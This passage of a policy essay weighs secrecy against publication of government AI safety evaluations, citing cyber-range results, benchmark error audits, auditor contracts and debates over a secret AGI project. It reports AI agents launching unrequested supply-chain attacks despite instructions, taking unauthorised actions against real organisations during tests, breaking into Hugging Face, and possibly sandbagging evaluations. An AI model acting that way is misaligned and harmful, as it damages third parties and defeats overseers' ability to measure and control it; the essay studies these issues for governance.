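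Attestation also can't show that the questions were good. If the answer key for a hacking test were wrong, the enclave would produce a genuine certificate for a wrong score. MLCommons warns that a good result on its benchmark does not mean a model is safe, only that the test found no critical weakness. It also notes that experts invented the prompts and that results differ considerably from actual behaviour. *TRUCE* includes methods for auditing the quality of a hidden benchmark, which is a separate task from keeping it hidden.

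In principle, a secure enclave could compare a model's score with a classified threshold and report only whether the model had reached it. The developer would not learn the threshold, and the government would not receive the weights. But this would not show whether the threshold was set correctly. If officials had set it at 35 tasks when 15 were enough to endanger a water system, the enclave would report that a dangerous model completing 20 tasks was below the threshold.

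Two parties can also run a double-blind test without telling the public anything. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report in the Gemini pilot, and nobody published a safety score. Outsiders learned a good deal about the method but not whether the model gave dangerous answers.

### Objections from both camps

Defenders of secrecy object that developers can game published criteria. The government could partly address this by publishing the kind of ability that counts while hiding the test questions and the exact threshold. A developer would then know, for example, that the government tests attacks on industrial control systems, but not which systems or how many successes are too many. The developer could still train a model to perform badly on every question that resembles such an attack, so testers would need ways to detect deliberate failure.

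Keeping the threshold secret also leaves some loopholes open. Under EO 14409, the 30 days of government access are counted back from the date a company plans to share a powerful model with trusted partners. A company that keeps the model for its own use never sets that date, so the 30 days have no start date. The company can work this out from the published order without knowing the threshold. The America First Policy Institute wants developers to be required to disclose any system above the classified benchmark level, whatever its stage of development.

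Critics of secrecy object that cleared reviewers may share the agency's assumptions. The Federation's proposal is open to this objection because it recommends research centres partly for their existing ties to the agencies that run the benchmark. The rules for these centres require a long-term relationship with the sponsor, which the Congressional Research Service reports is supposed to give them both deep knowledge of the agency's needs and the capacity to offer independent advice. These aims can conflict, because a centre that has worked on the same threats for twenty years will understand the NSA's test quickly but may also assume that those threats are the important ones.

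Even so, a partly independent centre is better than none. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, thinks outside assessors may be especially helpful in highly specialised or classified areas. A reviewer with a different sponsor might find more. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation has separately proposed a centre under the Commerce Department to measure and evaluate AI models. It would depend less on the intelligence agencies, but the government would first have to set it up.

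Critics can also object that the middle position relies on officials to decide what counts as a detail. Officials could publish a criterion as vague as "a serious threat to national security" and put everything useful in the annex. The cyber director's office has already claimed that it could not separate any passage of the White House framework for release. If the office that wrote the rules also makes the final decision about which parts are details, it could satisfy a law requiring a public summary while disclosing almost nothing.

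## Whether published test results help attackers

Anyone who divides a test into open rules and protected details has to judge how much each part would help an attacker. The case for secrecy depends on that judgement, but nobody has yet directly measured how much publication helps attackers. Publication also helps defenders, who may gain more or less than attackers.

### Comparing the two gains

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a way to compare these gains. In their framework, attackers' gains depend on how likely they are to get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other, and on whether they could use it. Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it, because an expert hacker may already know it and a beginner may not understand the paper.

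They ask whether defenders already knew of the problem, how many people would work on solving it after publication, whether a fix exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt the fix.

Suppose researchers find a flaw in a program that runs on 10,000 office computers, and the manufacturer needs 30 days to write a patch. If the researchers publish at once, anyone who reads the paper has a month to attack all 10,000. If they wait for the patch, and half the remaining owners install it each week, only about 600 computers are unprotected four weeks later. Never publishing is also risky, because software flaws are common and attackers will probably find this one themselves. These are the reasons to tell the manufacturer first and the public later, as Hall and colleagues recommend.

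If the finding is a way to make a virus spread more easily, a vaccine may take years, and for some viruses, such as HIV, scientists have never managed to make one. The method is also less useful to defenders, since a hospital can stock up on masks without knowing how somebody altered a virus. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about nuclear research, where a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Their framework therefore supports publishing most software flaws after a delay and withholding many biological methods.

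They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. But they were writing about research attackers could use, including code and trained models, and a test score contains much less. They also left out benefits unrelated to security, such as greater civilian control over science, so a score that helped attackers slightly might still be worth publishing.

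### The influenza papers

The best-known test of these ideas came from biology. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a virus, based on H5N1 bird flu, that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to estimate how flu would behave in people. H5N1 seldom infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it.

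Both teams had American government funding and submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government was to find a way to give those details to scientists and health officials who needed them. The board could only advise, but the journals held the papers back during the debate.

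Deleting the methods would not have hidden the basic result, because Fouchier had already described it at a conference in Malta that September. Anyone following the field knew that a laboratory could make such a virus.

In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The majority thought the revised papers would not immediately enable anyone to cause harm. Fouchier had made clear that his virus was much less deadly to ferrets that caught it through the air than many had believed. The board had also heard new evidence that knowing the specific mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in birds, and it worried that withholding data would damage international cooperation on flu. Officials had not found a practical way to share the deleted details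 with selected people. The papers appeared in May and June.

The board had therefore lowered its estimate of how much the papers could help attackers and raised its estimate of how much they could help defenders. A third of the voting members still opposed full publication of the Rotterdam paper, and the board did not decide that dangerous biological methods are generally safe to publish.

The benefit of publishing the two papers is almost as hard to establish as the harm. Nobody has publicly linked an attack to either paper in the 14 years since publication. Health agencies added the mutations to the lists that laboratories check when they sequence bird viruses, but nobody has shown that the lists prevented an outbreak. A virus might also become transmissible through other mutations, so finding none of the listed ones is only partly reassuring.

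### What AI testers have published

Most published AI evaluations reveal far less than the influenza papers did. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, describes how Anthropic's model performed on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. A later version finished it in 6 of 10, according to *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, a summary of AISI's May update by the trade site Tech Jacks Solutions.

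In September AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a different kind of test, which checked whether the model would launch attacks nobody had asked for, in particular supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people install. The model completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Criminals learn very little from this result, because they already want to attack people, but companies that run the model learn that they may need to confine and monitor it.

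On 1 December AISI published results for a harder network called Zero Energy, which had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI also disclosed that it had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Without that disclosure, readers would have thought the task was harder than it was.

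Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers, had to be more careful because one of its test suites uses real systems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company left out technical details because the manufacturers might not have fixed the flaws yet.

Biology testers have also published detailed work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless stand-ins for anything dangerous. They randomly assigned about half the participants to use only the internet and let the rest also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers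 turned off.

Only four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

These numbers are weaker evidence of safety than they look. The team had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without, but there were so few successes that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. An official summary that said only "no significant difference" would have been true but would have left out the possibility that AI helped quite a lot.

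The testers drew the line between open and protected material in different places.

| Test | Disclosed | Absent from the post, paper or press account |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on a simulated network (AISI) | Success rate, average steps, computing budget, weaknesses of the simulation | Records of the attacks and the flaws the model used |
| GPT-6 Astra on real systems (Irregular) | Number of challenges solved, comparison with an older model | Technical details of flaws that may lack a patch |
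| Both Astra models on Zero Energy (Help Net Security) | Success, time, cost, network layout, defences, the setup error | Working attack code and full records of the runs |
| Novices in a laboratory (Hong and colleagues) | Design, success criteria, models, results, analysis code | Participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks |

Testers can publish the design of an invented target more safely than the method a model used to break into it. AISI could describe the layout of the Zero Energy network because the company it was said to belong to was fictional. But the network's computers ran real software such as Windows, so a new technique that worked there might also work on a real office network.

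### What an attacker could learn from a score

A criminal can learn from a published score which model is worth trying and roughly what an attack would cost, but not how to break into a network. The results would probably be most useful to a moderately skilled gang deciding whether to spend time getting past a model's safeguards. AISI tests models with those safeguards off, so its results show what the gang could do with the model if it got past them. An ordinary customer could not easily find that out.

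Developers often publish much of this information themselves. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, which it had not yet released. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave transparency with the public and the security community as its reason. After such an announcement, a government that withholds its own test score is hiding only how large the danger is.

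Shevlane and Dafoe think a researcher who justifies publishing by saying that others have published, or soon will, should ask instead what would happen if the whole field followed the same policy. That is a good test for a government, which can set one rule for all its agencies. But a government can't stop criminals from testing a model themselves or a foreign institute from publishing. In July, weeks after White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing, AISI listed on its website a joint assessment with CAISI of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model.

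Scores for open models are a harder case because anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards, and attackers can use a published ranking to choose which free tool to use. They could also compare the models themselves, but they would have to build good tests first. AISI has nonetheless published results for two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This gap is useful to defenders because it suggests that a hacking ability found in a closed model today could be available to anyone within months.

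Short descriptions may also become more helpful to attackers. When the biosecurity board reviewed the influenza papers, it could assume that only trained virologists could follow them. A capable AI model might fill in steps that a paper leaves out, so more people could use the paper. In October 2026 AISI published a study of whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information. If agents become good at this, testers will have to withhold more than they do now to get the same protection.

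### What defenders gain

When AISI published the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, told them to take old systems offline, fix serious weaknesses within hours and disconnect from the internet anything that didn't need it. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, admitted that the advice wasn't new but said it had become more urgent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

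The NCSC could have given the same instructions without mentioning a score. The figures mainly help a security manager persuade someone to pay for the work. A finance director who has ignored general warnings may take more notice of a $168 run that defeated a network that, according to Haigh, may be better protected than many real ones. This benefit is plausible, but nobody has shown that organisations acted faster because they saw the figures.

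Published detail also lets readers correct exaggerations. CEPA wrote that Mythos had broken into previously secure critical infrastructure in the April test. In its own post, AISI claimed only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The model had failed a separate simulation of an industrial site, getting stuck in the ordinary computer systems before it reached the industrial ones. AISI also said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

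### Why a lack of reported misuse proves little

No public evidence shows that an attacker used AISI's results or the novice trial. But AI reportedly played a part in at least one serious attack. In late November 2026 hackers disrupted the online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* called the hack AI-powered. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the government had not said who was responsible by the time the Zero Energy results came out. Those results appeared too late to have helped the attackers, but earlier ones had been public for months, and outsiders cannot know whether the attackers had read them.

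Even a record with no known attacks would not rule out a substantial risk. Suppose testers had published 20 reports and none had been linked to an attack. At 95 per cent confidence, the chance that any one report would lead to an attack could still be as high as 14 per cent. If investigators noticed only half of such attacks, it could be as high as 28 per cent. A government might accept that risk if the likely attack would shut down an office for a day, but it could not accept it if the attack would cause a pandemic.

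The published cases are also not a fair sample, because people had already judged them safe to publish. Hong and colleagues consulted an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the risks and authorised publication. The developers' Frontier Model Forum, which had helped fund the trial, held one seat on the board. The board might have decided differently if AI had enabled half the novices to finish. The safe publication of a mostly reassuring result is weak evidence of what would happen if researchers published an alarming one.

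The clearest public evidence so far that AISI's testing can endanger outsiders involves harm done while a test was running. AISI disclosed that in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet, and keeping the scores secret would not have protected them.

### Evidence that would be stronger

An experiment could measure how much a published report helps attackers. Researchers might ask professional security testers to break into a simulated network using any of several AI models, and give half the testers AISI's published results. If the testers with the results chose better models and broke in sooner, the report would have helped them attack. Such an experiment could easily be too small, as the novice trial shows, so the researchers would first need a pilot to learn how often people succeed without the report.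 A biological version would have to use harmless organisms, as Hong and colleagues did, and would reveal less about a real weapon.

Developers could look for the same effect in their records by counting attempts to use a model for hacking before and after AISI published its score, and comparing the change with that for a similar model AISI had not written about. They would need to allow for how recently the model was released, because new models attract attackers anyway. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on general release for only two weeks when the Zero Energy results appeared, according to TRT Haber. Police could also check seized computers, which might contain the reports that a gang had read.

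The benefit to defenders is easier to test. The NCSC could send general advice to one randomly chosen group of organisations and the same advice with AISI's figures to another, then check which group fixed its systems sooner. If there were no difference, the case for publishing exact scores would depend on outside review and public accountability.

Testers could also keep a register of the findings they withhold, with a written prediction of the harm each would do if published. They could publish the entry for a software flaw once most owners had installed the patch, so that outsiders could judge whether the prediction had been reasonable. Dangerous biological findings might have to stay secret for decades, so only cleared reviewers could check those predictions.

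## Whether errors in closed tests go unnoticed

Outsiders can't count the errors in classified tests, so the best evidence on whether they go unnoticed comes from tests of ordinary abilities such as programming and mathematics. In 2026, several of these tests turned out to contain far more errors than their users had assumed.

Some apparent model mistakes are really errors in the test. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded models' answers to leading physics tests and sorted the apparent mistakes by cause. Some were real mistakes. In other cases, the grading program didn't recognise a correct formula written in an unfamiliar form, the question was ambiguous, or the official answer was wrong. A reviewer needs the question, the official answer and the model's answer to tell these causes apart, but outsiders may not be able to see any of them if the test is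 closed. Reviewers of a safety test should first suspect grading that rejects correct answers, because it makes a dangerous model look weak.

### Two public coding tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. OpenAI made it in 2024 after three engineers checked each of 1,699 problems from an older test. AI companies then used it widely to measure their models.

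OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the checking had missed many bad problems. At least six engineers re-examined each of 138 problems that o3, one of the company's models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In one case, the grading program required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so it rejected correct solutions that used any other name.

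The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems OpenAI chose to review, which were ones its model tended to fail, and unfair problems are common among those. For the full set of 500, the minimum is 16 per cent, or about 82 flawed problems. OpenAI also had some reason to blame the test, since it was reviewing its own model's failures.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from another company, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the test's 731 public problems. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious problems. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken, or 27.4 per cent of the public set. Human engineers, five to a problem, found 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. Neither review covered the problems that the filter had passed,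 so both counts may be low.

Some of the faults had raised scores. The best models were passing 80.3 per cent of the public problems. If 30 per cent were broken, as OpenAI estimates, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken problems had tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the public set and the agents in only 4.1 per cent, which suggests that using different kinds of reviewer can help.

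METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, checked SWE-bench Verified in another way. It found that the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing solutions written by recent AI agents. The rejected solutions were not necessarily wrong, since maintainers can turn down working code for reasons such as poor style. But a passing score can still exaggerate how useful a model is.

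Publishing the problems also damaged the test, because some of the answers ended up in models' training data. OpenAI got models from three companies, including its own, to reproduce details of the original fixes. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Keeping a test secret avoids much of this, and OpenAI now plans to invest in privately written tests.

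### An outside check on a random sample

The clearest evidence for outside review comes from BIRD, a test of how well models turn ordinary questions into database queries. *SALUS* (2026) checked a random sample of 200 of its 1,534 development problems by hand and found 68 wrong, or 34 per cent. Because the sample was random, this estimate applies to the full set, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

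BIRD's own team had meanwhile reviewed the test and released an update in November 2025. The update changed 21 of the 68 faulty problems that the outsiders found. The team had missed, or at least not fixed, the other 47, more than two-thirds of the total. An agency that reviewed its own secret test as carefully as BIRD's team did might leave about as many errors in place.

### A mostly private mathematics test

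FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, which has published only twelve of them. When it released the test, Epoch estimated that 7 per cent of the problems had errors. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reported that by October 2025 Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 per cent, though it assumed 10 per cent to be cautious.

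In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42 per cent of the original 350 in total, according to the change log in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

This example counts against a simple argument for openness. Outsiders could not read the problems, but the organisation that ran the test found, announced and fixed the mistakes. This took about 19 months from the launch. SWE-bench Verified was public, and OpenAI audited it 18 months after release. In both cases, the test's makers found the faults.

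AI models can now help check tests, which OpenAI thinks has made flaws much easier to find. A government agency could run such a model on a secure network and recheck its own questions without showing them to anyone. But Epoch had a strong reason to look for mistakes and admit them, because its reputation depends on the scores it publishes. An agency that publishes no scores has less to lose if an error stays hidden. Epoch's first estimate was off by a factor of six, and until Epoch corrected it, anyone who relied on it had no way to find out.

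### METR's correction

METR keeps most of its tasks private but publishes its raw data and analysis code. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, judged by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, and h is the time horizon. The number β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

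Until March 2026 METR's software also applied a penalty that grew with β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. The strongest models' curves therefore reached the halfway mark too late, which made their time horizons too long. METR (2026) reported that correcting the mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. Because the mistake was in the formula, it affected every model to some degree, whichever tasks METR had chosen.

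METR announced this mistake itself too, and logs the correction beside the results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Only about 15 per cent of its tasks are public, but outsiders can check the arithmetic without seeing the rest. For example, Gus Hamilton fitted a different type of curve to the data, and METR then tried that curve alongside several others. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable curves gave time horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

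The choice of tasks mattered even more. METR put Opus 4.6's time horizon at just under 12 hours with every task included, and at 7 hours and 11 minutes with only the private tasks. METR asked Anthropic whether the model had been trained on the public tasks, and Anthropic said it had not. METR suspects instead that a handful of tasks had a large effect. If a government had set a threshold of ten hours, the model would have been above it by one reasonable method and below it by another. An official who reported only whether the model had crossed the threshold would have hidden how close the decision was.

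A government could copy METR's arrangement by publishing whether a model passed each task and identifying the tasks only by number. Outsiders could then find a mistake like the penalty, but not a wrong answer key. Officials would still have to consider whether the pattern of results revealed which systems a model could attack.

### Three successes in ten attempts

A sound test with correct arithmetic can still mislead if the testers run it only a few times. If a model breaks into a practice network in three of ten attempts, its observed success rate is 30 per cent, but ten attempts are too few to show how often it would succeed in the long run.

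To find the plausible range, a statistician asks which long-run rates would make the result very surprising. If the model's real rate were 6.7 per cent, it would get three or more successes in ten only 2.5 per cent of the time. If the real rate were 65.2 per cent, it would get three or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time. The range between those rates, about 7 to 65 per cent, is the exact 95 per cent interval. More attempts narrow it:

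| Successes | Attempts | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 30 | 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 30% | 27% to 33% |

Suppose officials want to restrict any model that can break in at least half the time. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could still meet that threshold, because a model with a real success rate of 50 per cent would succeed three times or fewer in about 17 per cent of such tests. Thirty successes in a hundred attempts would be good evidence that the model was below the threshold. If officials had instead set the threshold at 5 per cent, three successes in ten would be enough to restrict the model.

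In a summary, officials might report only that the model "succeeded in 30 per cent of attempts and fell below the threshold". A reader would need to know the number of attempts and the threshold to tell whether the decision was safe or risky. UK AISI published its counts for two versions of Claude Mythos, three successes in ten attempts and six in ten, so readers can work out that two equally capable models would differ by at least that much by chance about a quarter of the time.

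The interval covers only chance variation between repeated attempts at the same task. It assumes that the attempts are independent and the scoring is correct, and it doesn't measure how results would differ on other networks. When the choice of tasks adds further uncertainty, the full range can be very wide. In January, a researcher at METR (2026) said they had no idea whether the true time horizon of a Claude model was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

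### Wartime patents

Secrecy may also slow the work of people who would have built on a result. The best evidence comes from a wartime patent programme that the economist Daniel Gross studied in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023).

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications. Inventors under these orders could not disclose their inventions or file for patents abroad, and the office stopped examining their applications. Many of the applications were in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all of the orders when the war ended.

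Gross compared companies' patenting in technical fields that received many secrecy orders with their patenting in fields that received few. Companies shifted their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960, long after most of the orders had ended. He also found that secrecy held back both commercial use of the inventions and the development of later inventions based on them. Secrecy did appear to achieve its main purpose of keeping sensitive technology out of public view.

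The government imposed secrecy on the fields that mattered to the war, and companies might have changed their research in those fields anyway when military orders dried up. Comparing fields over time reduces this problem but can't remove it.

The study applies best to testing methods. A better way to draw out a model's hacking ability is something like an invention, and other testers can't improve on it if they never hear of it. In the study, the effects outlasted the orders, so agencies that plan to declassify methods after ten years may find that researchers have moved to other subjects by then.

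Gross's finding about wartime secrecy carries over poorly to test scores. Secrecy kept inventors from selling what they had made, which gave their companies a commercial reason to work on something else. Government testers don't sell their results, so secrecy doesn't give them that reason. Gross also measured how much people invented, not whether anyone noticed errors.

### Evaluators who work under contract

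Private evaluators could catch some errors that a government or a developer misses, but they depend on developers for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually share private information under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Readers of the public version seldom learn enough to tell whether someone softened a bad finding or left it out.

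Epoch AI took the unusual step of describing the terms of its FrontierMath contract with OpenAI after contributors and researchers complained. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI paid for 300 of the questions and owns them. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show anyone else the questions or answers. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and did not have it when it announced the test in November 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote questions did not know who was paying.

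The test was therefore closed to the public and to OpenAI's competitors but largely open to OpenAI. Epoch arranged to withhold the answers to 50 questions so that it could test OpenAI's models fairly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 private questions in the hardest section. This does not show that OpenAI trained on the questions, but readers needed to know about the access to judge OpenAI's scores.

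METR has more freedom to publish its time-horizon results. Its policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. This protects a developer's unreleased products, but the public may learn of a worrying result only after the model is on sale. METR warns that its list of the most capable models is incomplete because it doesn't have the staff to test them all.

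In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. An outside investigator of such an incident needs records that the developer holds, and has to rely on the developer's cooperation unless it has the legal power to demand them. Readers of any such report should check whether it lists the records the investigator requested but did not get, and whether it says who could remove passages before publication.

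Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. An evaluator who stays for months could notice problems that a week of testing would miss, and could return to a model the company had replaced, if the company kept it available. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators need lasting access to the same version of a model to repeat a test, and that this access makes it harder for a developer to report only its best runs.

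But an evaluator inside the company may be no freer to speak than one outside. The Associated Press reported in November that the chief executives of the two companies had been promoting independent evaluators, though the companies could still limit the evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. The contract would have to let an evaluator publish a finding the company disliked and disclose that the company had cut something, even if the cut was justified.

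Brundage and colleagues propose rules to protect auditors from this kind of pressure. A company could correct factual mistakes in a draft but not influence its conclusions. Its board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or a version with sensitive passages removed. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the company and wait a while before taking a job there. Some of the people behind the proposal could benefit from it, because they work for METR and Apollo, which evaluate developers' models. Brundage and colleagues concede that no auditor can yet rule out serious deception by the company under review.

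### The auditors in the White House Accord

The auditors promised in the White House Accord have the narrower job of assessing whether each company's internal controls, monitoring and detection work properly. According to Crowell & Moring, the auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board. Because the company hires the auditor, it negotiates what the auditor may see. None of the Accord's four commitments requires the company to publish the report or limits what it may remove from a public version.

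The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so the companies under audit will have a large say in what counts as passing. They know their own systems best, but they have an interest in standards they can already meet.

An audit of controls can also miss a bad test. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, promises to test every new model for hacking ability and to delay any that scores above 20 out of 40. An auditor could confirm that Alder ran the test on time, recorded the score and followed its rule. If a third of the tasks rejected correct solutions, as happened in some of the public coding tests, a dangerous model could score 18 and Alder would still pass the audit. To catch the fault, the auditor would need permission to open the tasks and enough skill to solve them.

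The Accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press found that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance. New California laws go further on the quality of auditors by setting up a process for validating them. This process could keep out incompetent firms, but a competent auditor still can't warn the public about a faulty test if its contract forbids it.

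## Whether the government can classify AI research done outside it

The secrecy described so far mostly covers tests of models, but some people want the government to also make the research behind those models secret, including the training methods and the weights. The government could do this fairly easily with researchers who agree to work for it. It would have much more trouble silencing a university scientist or company engineer who hasn't signed a secrecy agreement, because the First Amendment protects most scientific writing.

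### Two arguments about a secret project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, made the best-known case for secret research in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published that year. In *IV. The Project* he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all mental work. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Their companies might stay nominally private and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing does.

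His main argument is about theft. A finished model is a file that a spy can copy, and a researcher can give away a training method in conversation. In *lock down the labs*, another essay in the series, he estimates that stolen methods could be worth as much to China as 10 to 100 times more computing power. He thinks only dozens of people at each company need the working details of a given breakthrough, which is few enough to vet and watch. But companies can't threaten leakers with prison or match an intelligence agency's knowledge of foreign spying. He also argues that no chief executive should command what may become a decisive weapon, and that competing companies will struggle to slow down together for safety.

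Securing such a project would be hard. The research organisation RAND found many ways to steal research insights, most of which involve people, which makes it important to divide knowledge among separate groups. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* suggests that the site would need tighter security than most of the secure rooms where officials now read classified information.

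The value of the stolen methods may also be smaller than Aschenbrenner estimated. He assumed better methods cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold each year, so a tenfold advantage equals a two-year lead. UK AISI measured a gap of four to seven months between closed models and two Chinese open ones, which at his rate would be worth a factor of only 1.5 to 2. The comparison is rough because it covers only hacking and leaves out unreleased models. The gap might also be small because Chinese companies had already stolen the methods, as he feared.

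Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argued the opposite in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expects that the leaders of an AGI project would hide it for months, for fear of rivals and a public backlash, while using the AI to build more powerful systems. Only a few dozen people would check whether those systems could be trusted. Company leaders and a few White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to ignore. Officials would invite few outside experts because each one could leak information.

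Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is an AI that doesn't share its makers' aims, run by people who believe it does. He warns that even if the AI did what they wanted, a tiny group could use it to seize power. He would still keep the weights away from terrorists, but he wants companies to publish their best internal test scores and their arguments that a system is safe. He also wants them to let at least ten thousand outside researchers use their unreleased models under monitoring.

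He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the safety problem. But more reviewers don't find proportionately more errors, and among ten thousand people some would probably work for rivals. He replies that rivals are already racing as hard as they can and that China's government will learn of the project anyway. He notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. His reply is more convincing about the project's existence than about its results, because a rival already working as fast as possible can still save months by learning which approach succeeded.

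Aschenbrenner agrees that Congress should know about such a project, and suggests that the Senate confirm its leading officials. That would help with the danger to democracy, but it would do little about scientific mistakes, because senators can't tell whether an AI is hiding its aims.

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would speed up the race and reward whoever cut corners, but he had already changed his mind before he published. *AI 2040*, a 2026 sequel to the scenario he co-wrote in 2025, favours a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*. This fits his earlier call for countries to slow down together, although they could do so with open or secret research. Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund that invests in AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its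 value*, and is not known to have withdrawn his argument.

His forecast still has time to come true. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in late 2024, and a 2025 executive order compared a federal AI effort to the original Manhattan Project. Neither the recommendation nor the order put private research under government secrecy. The essay *an ai manhattan project is not inevitable* offers a reason to doubt that the government will do so. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet private companies developed it and the military buys it.

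### The government's existing powers

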